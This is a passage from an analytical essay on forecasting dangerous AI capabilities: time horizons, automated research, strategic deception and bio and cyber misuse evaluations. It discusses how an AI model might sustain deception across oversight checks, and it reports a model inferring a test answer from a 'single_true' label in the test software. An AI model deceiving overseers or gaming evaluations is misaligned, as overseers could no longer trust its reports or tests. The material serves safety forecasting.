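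All the proofs also answered questions that people had already asked. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can derive the consequences of given premises but cannot come up with new ones, and uses general relativity as his example. When Einstein replaced Newton's theory, it fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned only by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

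The 2026 results support the first half of Zahavy's argument and leave the second half largely untested. The "price" of a tensor is a new concept, but the model could test whether it was a good one by trying to prove something with it. Einstein could not have used a proof checker to learn whether his premises were true of the world. A model trained only on text from before 1915 could in principle be used to test the claim directly, but existing models of this kind are too weak.

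## Forecasting which dangerous capabilities come next

The proofs of 2026 mostly combined existing ideas. A model could have found those combinations because it had stored so many methods, or because it was good at choosing among them. Forecasters need to know which explanation is right, because two models with the same score today may perform very differently on the next, harder kind of task.

In the earlier fact-and-step model, raising an AI model's reliability per step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. The same improvement in its chance of recalling each fact raises its chance on a task that needs ten facts from 35% to 90%. Suppose that two AI models take a test whose questions each need three facts and four steps. The broad model recalls 99% of facts and gets 90% of steps right, while the careful model recalls 87.2% of facts and gets 99%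 of steps right.

| Task | Broad model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 facts, 4 steps (the test) | 64% | 64% |
| 10 facts, 4 steps | 59% | 24% |
| 3 facts, 20 steps | 12% | 54% |
| 20 steps, with all the facts supplied | 12% | 82% |

A model with broad knowledge is more worrying than one that reasons carefully if a harmful task depends on many obscure facts, but less worrying if the task depends on carrying out a long plan, especially once the careful model can look things up.

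Real models with similar overall scores also differ, although the published differences are between subjects. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics.

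### The knowledge-led view

On one view, current models reason rather poorly and make up for it with enormous knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems. Some people who hold this view say that enough knowledge can raise performance as much as better reasoning does, but that performance improves less with extra knowledge than with extra intelligence. That would explain why AI has taken years to pass through the human range of ability, when many people expected it to be much faster.

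The fact-and-step model gives the exchange rate a definite value. Taking logarithms of P = f^m × s^n gives

ln P = m ln f + n ln s

so a 1% fall in s costs as much as a fall of about n/m % in f. On the test above, with three facts and four steps, a model that is 1% less reliable per step needs to know about 1.3% more facts to keep its score. On a task with three facts and 20 steps, it needs about 6.7% more. The trade also has a limit, because f cannot exceed 1. A model that gets 90% of steps right can never do better than 12% on a 20-step task, however many facts it knows.

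Stored procedures can get around that limit by making the task shorter, much as chunks do for a chess master. Suppose a 20-step task divides into four groups of five steps, and a model has a stored procedure for each group that it can apply as a single step. At 90% reliability per step, it succeeds 0.9^4, or 66%, of the time. If it has procedures for only two of the groups and must work out the other two step by step, its chance of success falls to 28%, and with no procedures it falls to 12%. Stored knowledge therefore makes up for limited reasoning skill much better on familiar kinds of work than on unfamiliar ones.

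If this view is right, capabilities will grow fastest where training data is plentiful or cheap to make. Developers can keep generating new problems in programming and mathematics and check the answers automatically. They can collect data on office work from the people who use their products. Experiments on living organisms are slow and expensive, so progress that depends on new biological data should come later. Forecasters should therefore watch what developers train on, since a dangerous skill would usually need its own supply of examples.

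Running out of human writing would not necessarily end such growth. Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, describes a loop in which a system thinks about a problem, acts, observes the result and stores what it has learned. The Go program AlphaGo began with human games and improved by searching for good moves and learning from games against itself. Its successor AlphaZero improved in the same way, starting with only the rules. Cotton-Barratt thinks such a loop could make AI transformative without strongly superhuman reasoning. However, the loop needs clear feedback, and most research does not provide the kind that a board game gives when it ends.

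The view does not imply that progress will be slow. One person who set it out at length saw only about a 20% chance that the need for data would seriously slow AI compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

### The reasoning-led view

Training may instead teach general skills, such as breaking a problem into parts or noticing a mistake, that carry over to fields the model was not trained for. If so, a dangerous capability could appear without any increase in the relevant training data, and forecasters should watch general measures of reasoning rather than the amount of that data.

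Some of the best evidence for this is GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games and on unpublished physics problems, and OpenAI's lower bound on matrix multiplication, all from 2026. Chess results also support it, since GPT-5 did better on random boards with more thinking time, although its chess knowledge was the same.

The knowledge-led view can explain much of this, because the games had a familiar general form, the physics problems were well-defined calculations, and the proof was produced with a checker. The index scores also suggest limits to how far skill carries over, since a model that set a record in mathematics fell behind in software. But the gaps are only a few points, and both models score near the top in both subjects, so the scores are compatible with a large shared skill and some specialised practice.

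The evidence fits a mix of the two views better than either one alone. Models seem to adapt well within a single task, particularly in fields like those they were trained on. There is less evidence that they can learn an unfamiliar field over weeks or months, as a new employee does.

### Long autonomous tasks

A model that can work alone for a long time could do more harm than one that needs frequent help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by how long its test tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that it completes half the time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, METR's usual method assumes that

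P = σ(k(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of five hours and a k of 0.7, a model would complete 33% of ten-hour tasks and 11% of forty-hour tasks.

The measured horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

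That is about tenfold a year, the same rate *METR Time Horizons* reported early in 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. That analysis predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but growth had not slowed by November.

Horizons can grow exponentially without any new kind of skill. If a model makes errors it does not recover from on a fraction e of its steps, it has even odds of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps. That is roughly 7 steps when e is 10%, 69 when it is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If a person takes a minute over each step, a model can make about one such error in 3,500 steps and still have even odds of finishing a forty-hour task.

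This calculation is consistent with both views, which differ on why errors became rarer. The knowledge-led explanation is that the models have practised more of the steps, while the reasoning-led explanation is that they have become better at checking their work, which should also help on unfamiliar tasks.

Time horizons cannot settle whether a model's success comes from knowledge or reasoning, because how long a task takes a person also depends on what they know. A programmer may spend four hours of a five-hour task reading the manual for an unfamiliar tool. A model that remembers the manual has only an hour's worth of work left, but it would still be credited with completing a five-hour task.

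#### How much the measurements can bear

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few very long tasks and the human times for those were often only guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

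A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes people. For tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, that time hardly predicted how hard the task was for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the straight-line assumption held up fairly well, which is reassuring for estimates of recent models' horizons.

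It is more doubtful whether the results apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work done by Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard for an employee.

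The knowledge-led view predicts such a gap, since no training text covers one company's projects and habits. But a newly hired human expert would not know them either, and METR's tasks supply most of what a person needs. A fair test would measure how much a capable outsider's performance drops on the same real tasks. Naam's ratios are also rougher than they look, because they depend on converting index scores into horizons.

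### Automated AI research

On both views, AI is likely to speed up AI research, because programming data is plentiful and developers deliberately train models to program. The views differ on whether AI can take over the judgement that research needs, such as choosing a direction when nobody can quickly check whether it is a good one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included tasks of that sort. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Together with the failures in Epoch AI's reinvention test, these results are moderately good evidence that models' judgement lags behind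 their performance on checkable work, but they do not show that judgement has stopped improving.

#### How much AI has already sped up research

Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on an index of many tests until October 2025, and about 29 points a year after that. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

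METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The AI-driven pace would then be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times the old one. With the same guess, a ratio of 1.1 would give less than 1.1, and a ratio of 2.9 would give about 2.5.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If so, 29 points may not represent nearly twice as much progress as 15. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable answers. Both views predict faster gains on such tests, so the estimate is better evidence of the speed of progress than of which view is right.

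#### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give somewhat different dates.

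| What the method extrapolates | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing experiments, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up in software research per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-up of labour that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |

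The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it seems, because several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on the companies' own reports. The full model also makes a strong assumption about judgement. In its median run matching the 1.7-fold pace, AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026. METR's failed evaluation designs are evidence against this, although METR's update tested public models and the companies have stronger ones in-house.

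The group had not expected such fast progress. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold pace by November. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had found progress running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The surprise may mean that the group's model was wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. The group mostly favored the first explanation, but the range of METR's estimates is wide enough that the second remains possible.

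The group had earlier based its forecasts on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They estimate how quickly the excess over 1 doubles. If programmers now work at 1.5 times their old speed, the excess is 0.5, so one doubling brings uplift to 2 and another brings it to 3.

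#### If judgement remains the bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows what would happen if AI sped up everything except judgement. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it k times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − a + a/k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest goes at its old speed, research goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast. Research could go 1.7 times as fast if AI did 41% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. So a large speed-up doesn't necessarily mean that AI has mastered the difficult part.

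One reply is that AI research may need little deep judgement, because much of it consists of listing twenty obvious ideas and trying them all, which models can do. Another is that METR has observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first reply is the more convincing of the two for familiar kinds of improvement. It is less convincing for inventing a new way of learning, since nobody knows that trying obvious ideas will find one.

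Someone who thinks models reason poorly can therefore still expect automated research within a few years. The two views differ more about what happens afterwards. On the knowledge-led view, there could be a period in which AI does most of the technical work while people still choose the direction, but on the reasoning-led view that period would be short or would not occur.

### Strategic deception

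Strategic deception means misleading people to reach a goal, over time and despite their checks. Models have read many descriptions of lying, so they can produce a plausible false statement with little reasoning. Keeping up a deception in a new setting is harder, because the model would have to track what each person knows, predict what they will check and keep its story consistent while its own circumstances change.

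On the knowledge-led view, sustained deception should be one of the later dangerous capabilities, because training data contains few complete examples and each setting is different. Supporters see this delay as good for safety while it lasts. If a deception has a 90% chance of surviving each check, it has only a 12% chance of surviving 20, so developers can protect themselves by adding layers of oversight.

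On the reasoning-led view, deception draws on the same planning and understanding of other minds that developers want for ordinary work, so it could improve quickly without anyone training it. A deception with a 99% chance of passing each check would survive the same 20 checks 82% of the time. This assumes the checks are independent. Overseers who all rely on the same record would offer much less protection than 20 independent ones.

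A model with weak reasoning can also carry out deceptions that need only one step. For example, a false report that nobody checks can do serious damage, even if the model could not have defended it under questioning.

### Could better learning cause a sudden jump?

If models succeed through vast knowledge despite weak reasoning, a better learning method could suddenly make them far more capable. A person improves more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than a game-playing program does. If progress with present methods slowed, developers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that learn from less data. Whoever found one could immediately use it with the computers and data already amassed for the old methods.

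Better reasoning would raise a model's success rate more if the model already had broad knowledge. The broad model from the start of this section succeeds on 12% of tasks that require three facts and 20 steps. If its reliability per step rose from 0.90 to 0.99, it would succeed on 79%. With the same improvement, a model that knew only half the facts would go from 1.5% to 10%.

Such a jump would be dangerous partly because safety research has mostly studied current models, and the methods for testing and monitoring them might not work on a system that learned differently. Google DeepMind, for example, assumes in its published approach to safety that general capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps. The new learning method might also be a short recipe, which would be easier to steal than a huge trained model.

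One reply is that learning will improve in stages. Better memory between sessions or practice on a wider range of tasks would each help a little. If the broad model's reliability rose from 0.90 to 0.95, 0.98 and then 0.99, its success on the 20-step tasks would rise from 12% to 35%, 65% and 79%. Developers would have time to react at each stage. Past progress looks more like this, with abilities rising in many fields at once. But the stages could follow each other quickly, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores within six months shows.

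Another reply is that the comparison with people may be misleading. Game-playing programs can easily play millions of games against themselves, so researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer. Their networks are also tiny compared with language models, and larger networks generally learn more from each example. People, meanwhile, start with abilities that evolution shaped over a very long time. The gap in learning efficiency may therefore close gradually as networks grow, without any single discovery.

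Automated research complicates both replies. If it comes before models learn efficiently, large numbers of AI systems could search for the missing method, and efficient learning might arrive sooner and more suddenly than it would through human research. Critics object that this is circular, because finding the method may require the strong reasoning those systems lack. Nobody has good evidence on this, so a sudden jump can't be firmly predicted, but it is a risk to prepare for.

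### Observations that would favour each view

The two views predict different results for several experiments that researchers could run now.

| Observation | Knowledge-led view | Reasoning-led view |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model further on mathematics alone | Little improvement in unrelated fields | Clear improvement in unrelated fields |
| METR-style horizons on familiar and unfamiliar tasks that take people equally long | The gap grows or stays the same | The gap shrinks |
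| Judgement tasks that developers have not trained on | They stay far behind checkable tasks | They improve along with checkable tasks |
| A game that punishes usual habits, such as chess in which holding the centre is bad | The model keeps its old habits | The model adjusts within a few games |
| Researchers remove a principle from a model and leave the facts behind it | The model cannot work the principle out again | The model can often work it out |
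| Examples needed to learn a new skill, from one generation of models to the next | About the same | Fewer |

The game with reversed habits needs human players for comparison, because people also struggle to drop habits that have always worked. A single odd failure should also count for little. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that even highly capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that excellent results on one type of task do not justify assuming broad ability.

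Similarly, if a model next year designs an evaluation that METR's staff want to use, that would support the reasoning-led view only if the model's developer had not trained it to design evaluations.

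## Known and new methods in biological and cyber misuse

AI companies publish rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, the rules distinguish between helping people reproduce known threats and helping them create new ones. Reproducing a known threat mainly requires knowledge that experts already have, but creating a new one also requires working out something nobody has recorded, so it should depend more on reasoning.

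### What the company thresholds test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming. OpenAI still used these levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

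Anthropic's policy has a similar pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, gives the wording of CB-1. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 in May, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* paraphrases the revised version.

| Company and area | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Helps novices "create known biological or chemical threats" | Can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
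| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use catastrophic weapons | Could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |

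An exploit is a working method of attacking software through a flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. Hardened systems have extra protection.

OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerns helping novices with known threats, and its higher one concerns helping experts with new threats. Because the thresholds differ in both the user's expertise and the threat's novelty, a model that greatly helped experts with known threats might not clearly meet either. A model also meets the higher threshold if it can use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without people, even for a threat that is already regulated. Meeting this condition requires reliability over many steps but not invention.

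A model could also approach Anthropic's higher threshold partly through breadth of knowledge. Specialists, like chess masters, are valuable largely because of the knowledge they have stored, so a model with the knowledge of several specialists could replace part of a team. Before the May revision, the threshold described help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that only made such a team faster might have met the old wording and not the new one.

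In cybersecurity, a model that discovers unknown flaws in weakly protected software could count as High. The Critical level also requires success against more and harder targets without human guidance, so the line between the two levels does not separate known methods from new ones.

### Recall, troubleshooting and design

Tests for the lower biological threshold mostly cover knowledge and troubleshooting, while tests for the higher one require models to predict experimental results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds. In the table, figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer, and the last two rows show how well predictions matched laboratory results, on scales where 1 is perfect.

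| What the test covers | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (90%) | 80% |
| Troubleshooting published procedures | 41% (45%) | 54% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 48% (63%) | 36% |
| Predicting how well altered gene-therapy viruses assemble | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |

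Refusals make the first result hard to interpret. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores mean Astra answered 38 correctly and declined about 16. It was right on 86% of the 44 it answered. If the refused questions were no harder than the others, Astra's knowledge was above the threshold.

Astra passed the troubleshooting threshold on procedures that scientists had written down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online, but it did not pass on well-known published procedures. If Astra relied on recall alone, the opposite would be expected. This suggests that it can apply general laboratory knowledge to procedures it has never seen. The comparison is loose because each threshold is the 80th-percentile score of a different group of scientists, 12 for the unpublished procedures and 19 for the published ones.

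The protein test resembles the open-book experiments described earlier. Researchers give the model about half the measurements and ask it to predict the rest, so it needs to remember less and infer more. Astra's predictions accounted for 40% of the variation, up from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the gene-therapy test, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.528 and 0.529. Astra also missed the thresholds on two further prediction tests, which used unpublished data on how viruses interact with their hosts.

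These results fit the view that models know more biology than they can derive, but they do not establish it. OpenAI set the threshold for the protein test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary. Nobody knows how well a leading biologist would do, or how much of the variation is unpredictable measurement noise. Predicting the effect of a given change is also only a proxy for designing something new, which is harder to test.

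OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 further for biology. The model did better than GPT-5.5 on biological tasks, but the extra training was not enough for it to reach the higher threshold, Critical.

A badly built design test can reveal its answer. OpenAI retired one in which the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model inferred the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

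Newer tests try to measure invention more directly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In another, the model has to devise a new computational method, and the test scores accuracy separately from novelty because a standard method can also give accurate results.

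Recent progress on knowledge and troubleshooting has been uneven. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which earlier models had already beaten the experts. It scored the same on a revised version that is harder to pass through shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of its score. But it did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and very specialised knowledge. In a longer task, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, which shows considerable skill at carrying out methods others had invented.

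### What people achieved with a model's help

Uplift studies measure what a person could do with a model, which the model's test score does not show. They give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare their results.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an uplift trial in which small groups of participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet score. Partly because of this trial, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them.

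Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices' lead over experts came from the models, whose abilities the novices did not fully use.

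The laboratory results are much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet. In summer 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. Only about four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

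The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Nine people finished in total, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate, and it does not show that models are useless in the laboratory.

The usual explanation for the gap between desk and bench is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by doing something and can hardly put into words. A simple calculation suggests that this is incomplete. Suppose that success requires a correct plan and then capable hands, and that the two are independent:

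P(success) = P(plan) × P(hands)

If a model raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 80% and the chance of carrying it out stays at 10%, success rises from 2% to 8%. Poor manual skill keeps both rates low but does not change the fourfold ratio between them. The ratio in the laboratory trial was only 1.4, so either the internet group already had plans nearly as good as the model group's, or the model group failed to use the better advice. Most people in the trial were therefore probably not held back by a lack of information beyond what a search engine could supply.

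Troubleshooting advice could still help people with some practice more than novices, because they can describe what went wrong and correct it, while a novice may not notice the mistake. Images and video could also convey some of what text leaves out. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more, but better scores on written tests are weak evidence that they would.

### What experts expect

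In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated how language models might change the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. For several hypothetical model capabilities, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% if the lower rate held and 14% if the higher rate held.

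One of the hypothetical capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested people and models, and found that models already matched such a team.

The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. Someone who expects a milestone after 2030 may picture a model that reasons well, plans experiments and guides a beginner through them. A model could pass the same test earlier because it had stored an unusual amount of laboratory knowledge, and it might then have few of the other abilities the expert had in mind. The laboratory trial is some evidence that this happened. But experts who were wrong by years about the test may also be underestimating what comes next.

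The median estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers adopted safeguards and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Screening restricts access to materials, so it can help whether a model recalled the dangerous information or derived it.

### Removing hazardous text from training

If a dangerous ability rests on recall, developers should be able to prevent it by leaving the relevant documents out of the training data. This should achieve much less if the model can derive the missing information or a user can look it up. Filtering the training data is therefore a practical way to test whether an ability depends on knowledge or reasoning.

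In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data that included documents related to biological threats and some on data with those documents filtered out. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training. These results are strong evidence that the original ability depended on stored information.

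However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them. Qwen and Llama could similarly use facts from DeepSeek-R1 that they had not produced themselves. A filtered model with a search engine can therefore use the removed information if it finds it online.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether models can derive a missing fact, because models of this size reason poorly and would seldom succeed even with all the premises. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reconstruction in *Connecting the Dots*, using harmless material. They trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example had named it. Such inferences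 were unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. So a filter that removes every direct statement of a fact can leave enough scattered evidence for a capable model to infer it.

Later work on a wider range of models is more encouraging for filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, and filtering worked better as models grew. The largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match the medical ability of unfiltered ones. If bigger models had been filling in the gaps by reasoning, filtering should have worked less well as models grew. But all these models were far smaller than today's leading ones and had no training in long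 chains of thought.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering had reduced a small model's performance on hazardous questions by 33% relative to guessing. The model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing gives 25%, so its lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Because the lead was small to begin with, the result does not show how filtering would affect a model that knew most of the answers.

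Filtering should offer the most protection when a novice uses a downloadable model without access to other sources, and the least when an expert supplies the facts. SecureBio's testers found that an earlier OpenAI model had blind spots on hazardous topics but reasoned well in general, and concluded that it might still help experts with sophisticated planning. They did not establish why it had the blind spots.

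### Known and new software flaws

Known methods are easier to tell from new ones in software than in biology, because public records show when each flaw became known. Testers can compare a model's performance on flaws published before its training, flaws published afterwards, and flaws nobody has reported.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Testers give the model the faulty code, a description of the flaw and the correction that fixed it, so the model only has to build an attack that uses the flaw, not find it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the results, which OpenAI measured without its normal safeguards.

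| Flaws | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, published | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Disclosed June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 |

The two tests are scored differently, so the fall from 100% to 39% does not measure contamination. The older test gives partial credit and combines five attempts on each flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of gaining full control. Comparing the two models on the same flaws is more reliable. Astra's relative lead was larger on the recent flaws, where memory should have helped least, although the 100% maximum score limited its measured lead on the older ones. Better recall of published attacks is therefore unlikely to explain most of its improvement.

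While working on the newer set, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself.

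Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that required finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successes used zero-day flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI has withheld the names and settings of the products it tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two groups meant the same thing by "hardened".

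Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other. In Anthropic's tests in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found many flaws in the Firefox browser but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April to a limited group, produced one 181 times, an improvement that a count of newly discovered flaws would mostly not have shown.

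A long attack can also succeed without any new flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average. If every step were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would require about 96% reliability per step. The simulation had no active defenders, so it mainly tested whether the model could keep going without making a fatal mistake.

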